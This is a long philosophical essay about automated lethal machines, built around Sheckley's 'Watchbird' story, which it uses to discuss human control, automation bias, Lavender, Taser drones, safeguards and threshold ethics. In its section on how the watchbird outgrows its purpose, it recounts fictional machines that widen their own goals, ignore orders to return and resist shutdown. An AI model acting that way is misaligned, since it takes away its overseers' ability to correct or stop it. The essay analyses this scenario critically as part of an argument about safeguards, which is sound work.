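Most governments accept automatic guns on ships. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* describes the Phalanx, first installed on a ship in 1980, which can on its own search for incoming missiles, judge whether they are a threat, fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute and check whether it has hit them. Nobody could approve each burst in time. But the officer who switches the gun on knows what it is likely to encounter in the next few minutes, while a soldier who lays a mine may not know who will step on it ten years later.

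The target matters too. In 2012 the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to defend ships and bases automatically, but not to select humans as targets. Newer versions of the Phalanx can fire at helicopters and small boats, which usually have people in them, so a weapon that targets only objects can still kill people.

An earlier decision probably counts as a decision to kill only if it is specific enough for the person making it to foresee what the device will do. The watchbird is closer to the mine in this respect, because its engineers know roughly how many people it will attack in a week but nothing about the particular confrontations.

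### Programming what a person may not do

The moral counterpart of the spring gun rule is that people may program a machine to do something only if an impartial person could permissibly do the same thing in the same situation. Francis and Karhu (2025), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call this the Reduction to Acts Thesis and argue that it is false. Someone who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition, which it may act on a thousand times or never. Francis and Karhu base one argument on the fact that other people can learn of a disposition in advance, and another on the fact that the programmer usually chooses it before she knows whom it will affect.

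In the first argument, a police department programs robots to respond to any hostage-taking by immediately killing both the kidnappers and the hostages. A human operator who gave that order during a real kidnapping would be doing something terrible. But if everyone knew about the robots, probably nobody would take hostages and the robots would never fire. So it may well be permissible to program them that way.

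An English court accepted something similar in 1820. *Johnson v. Patterson*, an American case of 1840, recounts how a man went to gather nuts in a wood where he knew the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns, trod on a wire and was shot. The English court admitted that the owner could not have shot him in person, but still found for the owner because of the warning. Parliament banned most spring guns in 1827, and the Iowa court later endorsed the view that a warning gives an owner no extra right to use force. The case also shows the argument's weakness, since the man had been warned and went in anyway.

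A threat that works only most of the time can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a country has a hundred kidnappings a year, each with one hostage, and negotiators bring ninety of the hostages home. Robots that killed every hostage would have to deter more than ninety of the kidnappings to save lives overall.

The watchbird's makers don't need this argument in Greco's case, because a policeman could also have shot him. They would need it if they wanted the machine to be harsher than a policeman, for example by killing without stunning first to frighten murderers more. Such a machine might deter a professional like Greco, but it would have less effect on people who are drunk, enraged or deluded. It also wouldn't protect the actor who points a pistol at a cashier, because he isn't planning a murder and so can't be deterred from one.

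The second argument concerns three unconscious patients with the same disease, which is about to take one of three equally likely forms. Each form would be harmless to a different patient and fatal to the other two. A drug would cure the two who would have died but kill the one who would have lived. Once doctors know the form, giving the drug means knowingly killing a patient who was in no danger to save two others, and most people would refuse. But suppose somebody must program a medical robot before anyone knows the form, and nobody can change the program later. Giving the drug cuts each patient's chance of death from two in three to one in three, so Francis and Karhu think it is permissible to program the robot to give it.

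The programmer knows that she would think it wrong to give the drug whichever form the disease takes, so perhaps she should think it wrong already. Francis and Karhu reply by imagining three separate drugs, each of which affects only one patient. Giving the first patient his drug halves his risk of death and does nothing to the others, so it may be worth the danger, as an operation might be for a man with cancer. The same is true of the other two patients. If it is right to give each patient their own drug, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to give all three drugs, which has the same result as giving the original one.

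This is a good argument, and it fits the city in which false alarms fall evenly, because the machine makes everyone there safer. It might even support a rule of shooting through a bystander to stop a man who is about to kill five people. A policeman who could see the bystander probably should not fire, but if every resident had the same chance of being the bystander or one of the five, the rule would make each of them safer.

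Many people would find that rule appalling. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's interest beforehand provides some justification for a program, not that it is always enough. They give the example of ambulances with automatic brakes that would not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board. This could also be in everyone's interest beforehand, yet it seems wrong. The justification is weaker for the watchbird when people's risks are unequal, as they are for the residents whose illness resembles the signs of murder.

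Engineers can't excuse a harsh rule by saying that it will rarely apply. Francis and Karhu calculate that if each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a certain kind of collision, a company that sells 100,000 cars has only about a 0.0045 per cent chance that none of them will meet it. A national fleet of watchbirds would likewise meet many situations that are unlikely for any one of them.

The philosopher Johann Frick would reject the second argument altogether. He thinks each step of a procedure must be justifiable to everyone at the time it happens, even if a machine carries it out. Otherwise, he fears, a doctor could justifiably start an automatic process that chose ten children by lottery from a hundred with paraplegia, killed them in experiments and cured the other ninety. Francis and Karhu answer that the process would be wrong because of how it uses the children. It would seem just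 as wrong to press a button that killed ten at random and then study their bodies, even though no one would at any stage single out a known child to die for the others.

They also say that when a machine kills, there may be no human act at that moment to justify. People instead have to justify programming the machine and releasing it. If that is correct, the watchbird's defenders are right that people decide, because people program and release it, but nobody decides about Greco in particular, as the critics say.

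A supervisor makes the second argument harder to use. If she can see the bystander and stop the machine from firing, she ought to stop it, and then the rule about shooting through bystanders achieves nothing. Francis and Karhu consider limiting their argument to machines that nobody can later override, but this makes the argument strongest for the machines that supporters of human control most want to avoid. They also suggest that if a program was fair to everyone beforehand, people might be permitted to let it run, as they might stick to the result of a fair lottery.

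### Does the person really decide?

If a person had to approve every shot, how she treated the machine's recommendations would determine whether she was really making the decision. People tend to follow a computer despite contrary evidence, or to miss things it doesn't report, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, and the gauges always were. When the computer missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer made a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

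Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a question closer to this one in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of pictures labelled as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its label, identified it as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answers more than half the time in one experiment and about two-thirds of the time in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

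The participants were not trained officers, and nobody's life was at stake. Those in the second study had barely seen the picture, so they had good reason to doubt their memory of it, and trusting the robot would have been sensible if it had usually been right. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a computer. Those who knew least about artificial intelligence were somewhat inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore help, but it may not remove the problem.

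Good approvers could greatly reduce the number of innocent people killed. In the invented country, the machine has 7,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Suppose every intervention kills, but approvers reject four out of five false alarms and one out of ten correct ones. The machine then kills 2,000 innocent people and saves 6,300. If the approvers accept whatever the machine proposes, it kills 10,000 innocent people and saves 7,000, the same as with no approvers.

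### Lavender and the strikes on Iran

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let staff adopt its choices without examining the data behind them. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

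The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers therefore agree that a computer system helped with the work and that people had to approve targets. The figure of 37,000, the error rate and the twenty seconds come from the officers, and the army has not confirmed them.

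If the officers are right and the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was a man would have caught hardly any of them. The officers also said that early in the war the army was willing to kill fifteen or twenty civilians to kill one junior militant. People, not the computer, set that limit, and a perfectly accurate list would not have changed it.

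Less is known about the American air strikes on Iran in 2026. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) says that the strikes reportedly used artificial intelligence to select targets, and that reports credited it with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number in a short time. In a June Bloomberg story published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official says that its systems "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts could be true, since a computer can propose targets for people to approve. The official doesn't say how long anyone looked at each proposal or how often anyone refused one.

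One strike hit an elementary school next to a naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The deaths alone do not show that a computer chose the school, because people could have made the same mistake without a computer.

The Pentagon's plans are clearer than its conduct in Iran. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the Pentagon envisions in the new text systems in which artificial intelligence starts an action while people monitor it, and says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous weapons. A spokesperson for the military's Joint Staff confirmed that the doctrine has a new chapter on artificial intelligence.

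### What control would require

Jungherr and colleagues hold that meaningful human control requires a person who understands the machine, can monitor it in real time, can stop it and answers for the result. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds some practical detail, such as showing operators which actions they must perform and which the system will, and giving them clear procedures for switching its functions off.

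Even with all of this, a machine could leave its operator with little to do but agree. The students in the flight experiment had accurate gauges and often followed the computer anyway. The operator therefore needs to see the street itself as well as the machine's conclusion about it. Requiring her to record her own judgement before she learns the machine's recommendation would probably help. She also needs a workload that lets her look properly, and the freedom to refuse without first proving the machine wrong.

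A city could test whether its approvers were really in control by mixing known false alarms into their work, with the weapon disconnected, and counting how many they rejected. Airports test the attention of baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them false images of guns and knives. If the approvers accepted nearly all of the false alarms, the city would know that its safeguard was not working.

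A government might not want to know whether the person who approves each killing has any real influence on what happens. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, and in every country fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of artificial intelligence. A government therefore has a political reason to require a person's approval, whether or not it changes anything.

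Real control also takes time. An approver with ten seconds to study the scene might notice the film crew and save the actor, but by then Greco would have shot the stranger. An approver with two seconds might save the stranger, but would have to rely on the machine's assessment of almost everything else.

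## Are there safer alternatives, and would the machine stay as approved?

An approver with two seconds to decide has a hard choice mainly because the shock may kill. If the machine only knocked Greco down, most of its mistakes would be reversible, and the police could find out afterwards whether he was a murderer or an actor. The government's man in Sheckley's story ignores this possibility when he says there is no other way, as if the only alternative to the watchbird as designed were to let the murders happen.

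People make similar claims for real machines. In May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, who runs Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, announced that the company was developing Taser-armed drones to stop such attacks. He complained that after school shootings "we get stuck in fruitless debates" (AI News, 2022). Most of the company's ethics advisers resigned, arguing that there were "far less harmful alternatives" (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022).

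Smith and the government's representative should compare the machine with the best alternative a government could choose, but both compare it with doing nothing.

### When is killing necessary?

Most moral theories of self-defence require lethal force to be necessary, so they permit it only if no less harmful means would protect the victim. American "stand your ground" laws, which spread after Florida passed one in 2005, drop this requirement, as The Philosophers' Magazine points out.

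The requirement means that each extra degree of force needs its own justification. In the invented city with a hundred murders a year, the machine prevented seventy of them and killed ten harmless people. Suppose a version that could only stun would prevent sixty-six murders and kill one harmless person. Compared with that version, the lethal machine saves four more victims but kills nine more harmless people. It is still much better than no machine, but its lethal power is unnecessary. If the stun-only version prevented just forty murders, the lethal machine would save thirty more victims while still killing nine more harmless people, and the city would have a much harder choice.

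Philosophers disagree about whom the requirement protects. Some think unnecessary force wrongs even a murderer. Others think a deliberate murderer has no complaint against it, and that the requirement is meant to protect people who only look like murderers. A city can adopt the requirement without settling this, because its machine will encounter both murderers and people who only look like them.

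Police officers work under a more detailed version of the rule. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which guide governments but are not a treaty, officers should try non-violent means first as far as possible. They may shoot to kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Before firing, they must identify themselves and give a warning, unless this would be dangerous or pointless. Afterwards they must get medical help for anyone they injured and report what they did.

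The watchbird that kills Greco gives no warning, though it seems to have identified him while he was still leaning against the building with his hands in his pockets. A siren at that moment might have sent him home, and his victim would have known to stay indoors. A warning might have been useless later, once he was aiming.

Under the UN principles, governments should also give officers a wide range of equipment, including non-lethal weapons, so that they can vary the force they use. A policeman who carries only a pistol may have no milder way to save a hostage, but his department chose to send him out with nothing else. Similarly, a government that orders a machine that can only kill can't excuse the killing by saying the machine could do nothing else.

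### A machine with no life to defend

The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, accepts nearly all of Arkin's hopes for armed robots and concludes that the robots should not be lethal. If a robot is expendable, aims better than any soldier and thinks faster, it could move closer and shoot an enemy in the leg or take his rifle away. Like Riesen, Wood thinks shooting to kill is harder to justify for a robot than for a soldier, because a robot has no life of its own to protect. He likes an engineer's description of a "dream machine" that takes an enemy's rifle, saws it in half and hands back the pieces.

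Wood also argues from the laws of war, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and require states to check new weapons against those laws before using them. He thinks a state would therefore have to show that the power to kill gave its robots a real military advantage. He also wants it to show that the robots need to make the decision to kill by themselves. If a robot expects to have to kill, it can ask a person for permission. If nobody answers in time, it can still do anything that it doesn't expect to be lethal.

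This is a strong argument against a robot that kills to protect itself, but the watchbird kills to protect somebody else. A battlefield robot that moves closer to check whether a man is armed may risk only itself, but the same delay in a classroom also puts the children at risk. A man shot in the leg can also still fire a gun. Wood admits that his caution might sometimes lead to civilian deaths. He expects non-lethal robots to cause far fewer deaths on average, and he may be right, but he has no figures to support this.

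He also suggests that people could give robots blanket permission in advance to use lethal force. This would save time, but no one would decide whether the robot should shoot a particular man, and getting that decision was the main reason for asking permission.

### What the alternatives give up

The drawback of a non-lethal machine is that people die when it fails to stop a murderer. A watchbird stuns Dinelli, a panicking thief, while he is pointing a gun at a grocer, and the gun goes off as he falls. Nobody is hurt, but the bullet could have hit the grocer. Real stun guns also work by making muscles contract, and they have a short range and may not get through body armour. Somebody then has to arrest the attacker before he tries again. But a weapon that rarely kills can save many lives overall even with frequent false alarms, as the worked example showed.

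A milder weapon may also tempt people to use force more often. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes three studies of whether Tasers change how much force police use. In Chicago, force rose by 10 per cent after officers received Tasers, and they fired their guns no less often, though incidents fell after Axon changed its training. In Britain, officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. Las Vegas officers did use Tasers in place of greater force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. The officials who set the machine's threshold might feel the same temptation, and they could accept many more false alarms once each one was unlikely to kill.

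The number of lives lost by waiting for human approval depends on the attack. Most mass shootings end within two minutes, according to Justin Marston, whose company sells drones to schools. If the victims were spread evenly over those two minutes, a fifteen-second wait for approval would lose about an eighth of the lives that an instant response could save. An attack like Greco's, with one victim and one bullet, leaves almost no time for approval. Waiting therefore loses the smallest share of lives in long attacks with many victims, where a person can also most easily see what is happening.

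Limiting the machine to certain places and times would leave everyone outside them unprotected. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reports an *Education Week* count of thirteen American school shootings that injured or killed someone between January and late May. The country has thousands of murders a year, so a machine confined to schools would miss nearly all of them. It would also pose no risk to nearly all the people whom a patrolling machine might attack by mistake. A city could instead limit the machine to guarding, for example, people who have received death threats and ask for protection. It would still miss most murders, but the people it guards would have agreed to the risk of a false alarm, although their visitors would not have.

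Other ways of preventing murder don't require killing anyone, but their effects are less certain. In the 1990s, Boston police and community workers warned gangs that a killing would bring a crackdown on the whole gang, and offered help to members who wanted to leave. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2001) found that youth murders fell by 63 per cent. Murder was also falling in many other American cities, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the programme caused.

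Monica Bhatt and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Chicago with 2,456 men at very high risk of shooting someone or being shot. The programme offered eighteen months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change thoughts that lead them into trouble. It had no clear effect on the trial's main measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and murders fell by 65 per cent, but this could have been chance.

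Neither programme comes close to proving that a city could do without a machine that stopped seventy per cent of murders. The city could also use both, since a jobs programme works long before anyone attempts a murder. But if the jobs programme prevented twenty of the hundred murders, the machine could stop only fifty-six of the remaining eighty, and its defenders should claim that it saves fifty-six lives rather than seventy.

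### Drones against school shooters

Before proposing drones for schools, Axon asked its ethics board in 2021 about a stun gun that police could mount on a drone. After a year's discussion, the board voted eight to four against even a small trial in which officers would use the drones only to avoid firing their guns. Less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced his plan for schools, which the board had never evaluated. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

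In a 2019 book, Smith imagined a shooting at a daycare centre. A computer hears the shots, a drone drops from its mount, and police fire its Taser remotely, all within two seconds. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) retells this scene and reports the company's estimate that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings. Axon did not share its analysis, so nobody outside the company could check the figure.

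Marston's company has since put a different drone into a real school. According to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, Deltona High School in Florida began using the company's Campus Guardian Angel system in autumn 2026. When a member of staff raises the alarm, pilots in Texas launch drones from boxes around the school, aiming to reach the attacker within fifteen seconds. They try to distract him with sirens and strobe lights, spray him with pepper gel and, if that fails, ram him at up to sixty miles an hour. Marston says the company will ask the police for permission to use force but won't wait for it in an emergency.

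The drones carry only non-lethal weapons and a person flies each one, so they are not automated lethal systems. They are also limited in where they can operate. They already offer an alternative to both a machine that kills by itself and leaving gunmen alone.

Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting, so nobody knows whether they would save anyone. A gunman could shoot them down, and they can't get through closed doors. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that he would first ask schools whether they had done "all of the other things that are far more likely to prevent deaths", and he thinks expensive technology can distract them from lockdown drills and staff training. The drones cost about $8 per student a month, according to the Texas Tribune, or about $163,000 a year for a school with Deltona's 1,700 students. That money could pay for one or two counsellors.

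Still, the company has identified a real problem. At Uvalde, police entered the school within minutes but took more than an hour to confront the gunman, who had a rifle. They had reason to fear him, and a drone would have felt no fear. Wood's argument about machines with no lives to lose is most convincing in a case like this, provided someone can open the classroom door for the drone.

### How the watchbird outgrows its purpose

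At first the watchbirds cut violent crime by half, then by half again, so they would have passed a trial of a few weeks. Then one of them knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and Gelsen realises that it counts killing animals as murder. He thinks the circuits may need some adjustment, but he first tells his engineer to have the meat packers mechanise their work, which means people must adapt to the machine's mistake.

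The trouble comes partly from the engineers' loose definition of murder as an act of violence such as "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions of a living organism", which also covers butchery, surgery and swatting a fly. The definition probably did little harm until the learning circuits began using it to search for murders without the usual signs. The watchbirds stop an execution, then protect a deer from a hunter. Eventually they stop farmers from ploughing because they have come to classify the Earth as alive.

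The circuits were added because of pressure for a higher catch rate. If a machine stops seventy per cent of murders, each murder it misses has a victim, and perhaps a family who will ask why the machine did nothing. People who were spared a false alarm because the threshold was strict never know it, so they don't complain if it is loosened. A government that responds to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

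The police also lose the ability to manage without the machine. Before the watchbirds have proved themselves, the captain cuts his homicide squad to a skeleton crew and finds its officers other work. When murders later rise to fifty per cent above their old level, he has to call his men back. A city that had let its detective force shrink for twenty years would find it much harder to rebuild. Suppose it once had a hundred murders a year, has thirty with the machine, and would now have a hundred and thirty without it. The machine's makers could say that it prevents a hundred murders a year, although thirty of those would happen only because the city had come to rely on it. The machine might then pass the test of necessity only because the city had let its alternatives disappear.

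By the time the government wants to shut the watchbirds down, it can't. They have orders to return for repairs, but their order to preserve life is stronger. When one factory turns off some of its machines, the others conclude that they are alive too and refuse to come in. The manufacturers build armoured machines called Hawks to hunt them. The Hawks also learn, and nobody controls them remotely because that would be too slow. The story ends when a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill.

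### Slippery slopes

A critic could dismiss all this as a slippery slope argument. Someone who claims that a stun drone today means Hawks tomorrow has to explain why each step would lead to the next. Long chains are also less likely than they sound. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about a third.

But the first steps are well documented, even with machines that don't learn. The American Predator drone began as a surveillance aircraft in the 1990s, and the military armed it with missiles in 2001. Renic and Schwarz describe how the list of people it could be used to kill then grew. In 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb disposal robot and used it to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. They may well have been right, but nobody had bought the robot for that purpose. Friedman and colleagues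 cite reports of officers using Tasers, which are supposed to spare people from bullets, on young children and people in handcuffs. Axon's plans went from a small police trial to schools across the country in under three weeks, and Marston's company is already developing systems for workplaces and places of worship.

People sometimes stop a technology's use from expanding. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed themselves a week later after protests. Axon refused to put facial recognition on its body cameras after its ethics board advised against it, and it has promised never to build lethal drones.

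Some widening of a machine's use is also harmless or good. If a machine approved for stopping shootings proved just as reliable at stopping stabbings, it would be strange to forbid that use because nobody had thought of it at first. So a critic needs to show that the new uses would be worse than the approved one, and that the people in charge would probably allow them anyway. That is plausible for a city-wide lethal machine, given how officials would hear about the murders it missed, but less so for drones that stay in their boxes until a teacher presses a button.

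### Safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is to remove the learning circuits, as Gelsen wanted. The machine would then miss some murders it could have learned to prevent, and probably more over time as murderers learn to avoid it. Engineers would still need to patch security flaws, so the software couldn't stay the same forever, but the city could test each changed version as a new machine. Controlling changes to the software wouldn't stop the police from sending the machine somewhere new.

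Axon's board also tried to control how the drones would be used. It wanted elected officials to authorise them and police rules to ban every use they did not expressly permit. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon each time, and nobody could give it a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun. The police would publish a report and video of each use.

Eight of the twelve members still voted against the trial because they doubted that police departments would enforce the rules. Friedman and colleagues note that the United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and that American courts often protect officers from being sued. In an average year, Florida police employed nearly 1,100 officers who had previously been fired by an agency. The four members who voted for the trial thought the safeguards were good enough to try the drones in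 a few cities, given that police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. A few well-chosen cities could probably have followed the rules. The majority's argument is stronger for what would happen after a successful trial, when less careful departments would want the drones and Axon's competitors might sell them with fewer safeguards.

An expiry date makes officials approve the machine again to keep it running. In 2001 Congress authorised force, with no end date, against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had harboured them. More than a decade later, presidents relied on the same law to fight Islamic State. Congress did set expiry dates for some of the surveillance powers it granted that autumn. It extended them several times, but one of the most disputed lapsed in 2020, so expiry dates sometimes work, though slowly.

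The machine could also be designed to run out of power quickly. The watchbirds ignore their order to return because it conflicts with a stronger one, and their engineers expect them to keep flying for six months to a year. If they had carried only a day's power and only a person could recharge them, the government could have stopped them within a day by not recharging them.

Independent testing would catch some problems before they killed anyone. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that companies often claim their products make people safer without independent tests to prove it. The school trials won't provide that proof either, because they will almost certainly end without a shooting. The United States has about 100,000 public schools. Even at thirty shootings a year across all of them, the eight schools that Florida and Georgia first chose would together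 have one about every four hundred years on average. High schools are at greater risk than most, so the interval may be shorter. The trials can still show how often staff raise false alarms, how quickly the drones arrive and whether they injure anyone by accident.

Testers can assess only the machine as it is when they test it, and only for the uses they think of. The watchbirds would have passed a test with murderers and pedestrians, since nobody would have thought to include a fisherman. Testers would therefore have to keep checking the machines after deployment and have the power to ground them. The city would also have to keep training and paying a full homicide squad through years when it had little to do, and eventually a council short of money would want to cut the squad.

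## Can enough lives outweigh the principle?

If a machine has passed its tests, has no learning circuits, and kills only when nothing milder would work, most of the contingent objections no longer apply. An opponent may still believe that only a human may decide to kill. The lives to weigh against this principle are the extra ones the machine saves by acting without waiting for an officer's approval, minus any extra harmless people it kills.

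That figure could be ten people a year for one machine, a thousand for another and ten thousand for a third. Whether an opponent should treat the three machines differently depends on how strong he thinks the principle is.

### Absolute, defeasible and threshold views

An absolute prohibition has no exceptions, so it rules out all three machines. An absolutist can still believe the ten thousand deaths matter. He can say that the murderers would be responsible for them, and that a government should protect people by every permissible means, but that using the machine is not permissible. This position is consistent, but when ten thousand lives are at stake, he needs a very good explanation of why it is so terrible for a machine to shoot Greco.

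Absolute prohibitions also have trouble with risk, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006. Suppose that each time a ship's gun automatically fires at a missile, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will kill the crew of an aircraft. An absolutist who forbids any chance of a machine killing someone has to ban the gun. If he tolerates a chance of 1 in 1,000, he can allow each use, but after about 700 uses the gun will more likely than not have killed somebody. He can reply that his principle forbids aiming machines at people and doesn't cover accidents, which would allow the gun but still rule out the watchbird.

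On a defeasible view, there is always a moral reason against machine killing, but every life saved counts against that reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold a view like this, since they concede that much better behaviour by machines could outweigh their objection. Whether saving ten lives is enough depends on how strong the reason is. Someone who regards machine killing as an insult to the attacker will probably accept the machine that saves ten, while someone who thinks it almost as bad as murder may hesitate even over a machine that saves a thousand.

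On a threshold view, deploying the machine is permissible only if it saves enough lives. If the threshold is a thousand, deploying a machine that saves 999 people is still impermissible. Most people who hold such views would reject a machine that saves ten people and accept one that saves ten thousand, but they might disagree about one that saves a thousand.

### Moore's thresholds and Alexander's objection

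The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended thresholds in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article on whether Israeli interrogators could ever be justified in using torture. He thought it wrong to torture one innocent person to prevent the torture of two others, but permissible if it would save a whole city. Consequentialists have difficulty with the first judgement and absolutists with the second, but Moore thought a sensible morality should keep both.

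Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, replied in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any threshold is arbitrary. If the machine is permissible when it saves a thousand lives, there must be a reason it is impermissible when it saves 999. The thousandth person is no more valuable than the others, and the attacker has the same rights in both cases.

He also pointed out that thresholds have strange results in cases just below them. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and the machine would save 999. A city could withdraw police protection from one more resident, whom a murderer will then attack unless the machine is there. The machine is now permissible, and it saves all thousand people, including him. Nobody has died, and 999 people are much better off, but it is hard to believe that putting a man in danger could make the machine permissible.

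Moore had already compared finding the threshold to the puzzle of how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the exact number, but three stones are too few and ten thousand are enough. Likewise, we may be sure that ten lives are too few and ten thousand are enough, even if we can't say whether a thousand are.

This answers anyone who demands an exact number, but Alexander can accept a blurred line and still ask why there should be a line at all. A better reply is that many other moral judgements also lack an exact number. The laws of war forbid an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, and nobody can say exactly how many deaths are excessive for a given target. If the lack of an exact number discredited thresholds, it would also discredit this rule and the rule that defensive force must be proportionate.

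Thresholds may also differ from one wrong to another. In an encyclopedia article, Alexander and Moore distinguish a fixed threshold from one that rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes more to justify stepping on a baby than on a snail. If the threshold rises, the strange cases are less of a problem for the watchbird, because the threshold for a minor wrong may be low. If a policeman could permissibly have shot Greco, letting a machine do it is probably a much smaller wrong than torturing an innocent person, so saving even ten lives might justify using the machine.

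Other thresholds are far higher. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer allowed a country to attack civilians deliberately only in a "supreme emergency", such as imminent defeat by the Nazis. Ten thousand murders a year would not meet that standard, because they would not threaten a large country's survival. But Walzer was writing about deliberately killing innocent people, so his standard doesn't easily apply to a machine aimed at murderers.

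### How many lives for each killing?

In Moore's example, one act of torture saves a city, whereas each watchbird intervention usually saves only one person. A machine that saves ten thousand people a year instead of ten will also kill about a thousand times as many, if it is equally accurate and equally deadly. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to decide whether to apply it to each killing or to the whole fleet.

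The invented country shows how much this matters. Its machine saves 7,000 people a year compared with having no machine at all.

| Chance that an intervention kills | Victims saved | Attackers and harmless people killed | Victims saved for each person killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 7,000 | 17,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 7,000 | 1,700 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,000 | 17 | About 410 |

A threshold of a hundred lives saved per killing would rule out the first two machines and allow the third. Doubling the population would double the number of people each machine saved, but the last column would stay the same.

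The argument for judging the fleet as a whole is that the government makes a single decision to deploy it and should consider all the consequences. But if only the total mattered, a large country could pass the threshold just by having more people. The same machine might be permissible in the United States but wrong in Iceland, which has only a handful of murders in most years. It would be strange to deny an Icelander the machine's protection because his country has too few people.

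Asaro and Heyns should also prefer to count by killings, because they think the machine wrongs each person it kills. If they are right, appeals to a huge number of lives saved are misleading, because saving ten thousand lives by ten thousand killings is no easier to justify than saving one life by one killing. Defenders would do better to make the machine less deadly.

### If the mayor is unsure

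A mayor may not know whether the principle is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose treating doubts about morality somewhat like doubts about facts, by weighing each moral view according to how likely it is to be right, at least when the views are comparable. For the mayor, this might mean deploying the machine if

N > pW

N is the number of lives the machine saves on balance in a year, p is the probability that the principle is true, and W is how bad a year of machine killing would be if it is true, measured in deaths. If the mayor thinks the principle has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that breaking it for a year would be as bad as 5,000 deaths, she needs the machine to save, on balance, more than 1,000 people a year (20 per cent of 5,000). That rules out the machine that saves ten people but not the one that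 saves ten thousand.

It isn't clear where the figure of 5,000 could come from. Someone who believes in the principle may deny that any number of deaths is as bad as breaking it. If the mayor represents this view by making W infinite, even a one-in-a-million chance that it is right would rule out the machine. But another absolutist may say that a government must protect the innocent no matter what. That view would put an infinite number on the other side, and the formula would then give no answer.

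She could instead act on whichever view she thinks most likely. This avoids the invented number but ignores how much is at stake. A mayor who was 51 per cent sure the principle was false would deploy the machine to save a single life, even if she thought breaking the principle might be a grave wrong. Some philosophers, such as Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole approach. They hold that what someone ought to do depends on which moral claims are true, not on how confident she is in them.

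The mayor can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an option both sides accept. If requiring human approval would lead to only a few more deaths a year, or a weapon that only stuns would save almost as many people, either would be a sensible choice for someone in doubt. Neither would help in Greco's case if only an immediate, lethal shock can save the stranger.

### What people think

In 2020 Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. About 61 per cent opposed them and 17 per cent were unsure, so roughly three-quarters of those with a firm opinion were opposed, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) pointed out. Many opponents gave more than one reason. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion* reports that 66 per cent of them thought letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and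 53 per cent thought such weapons would be unaccountable.

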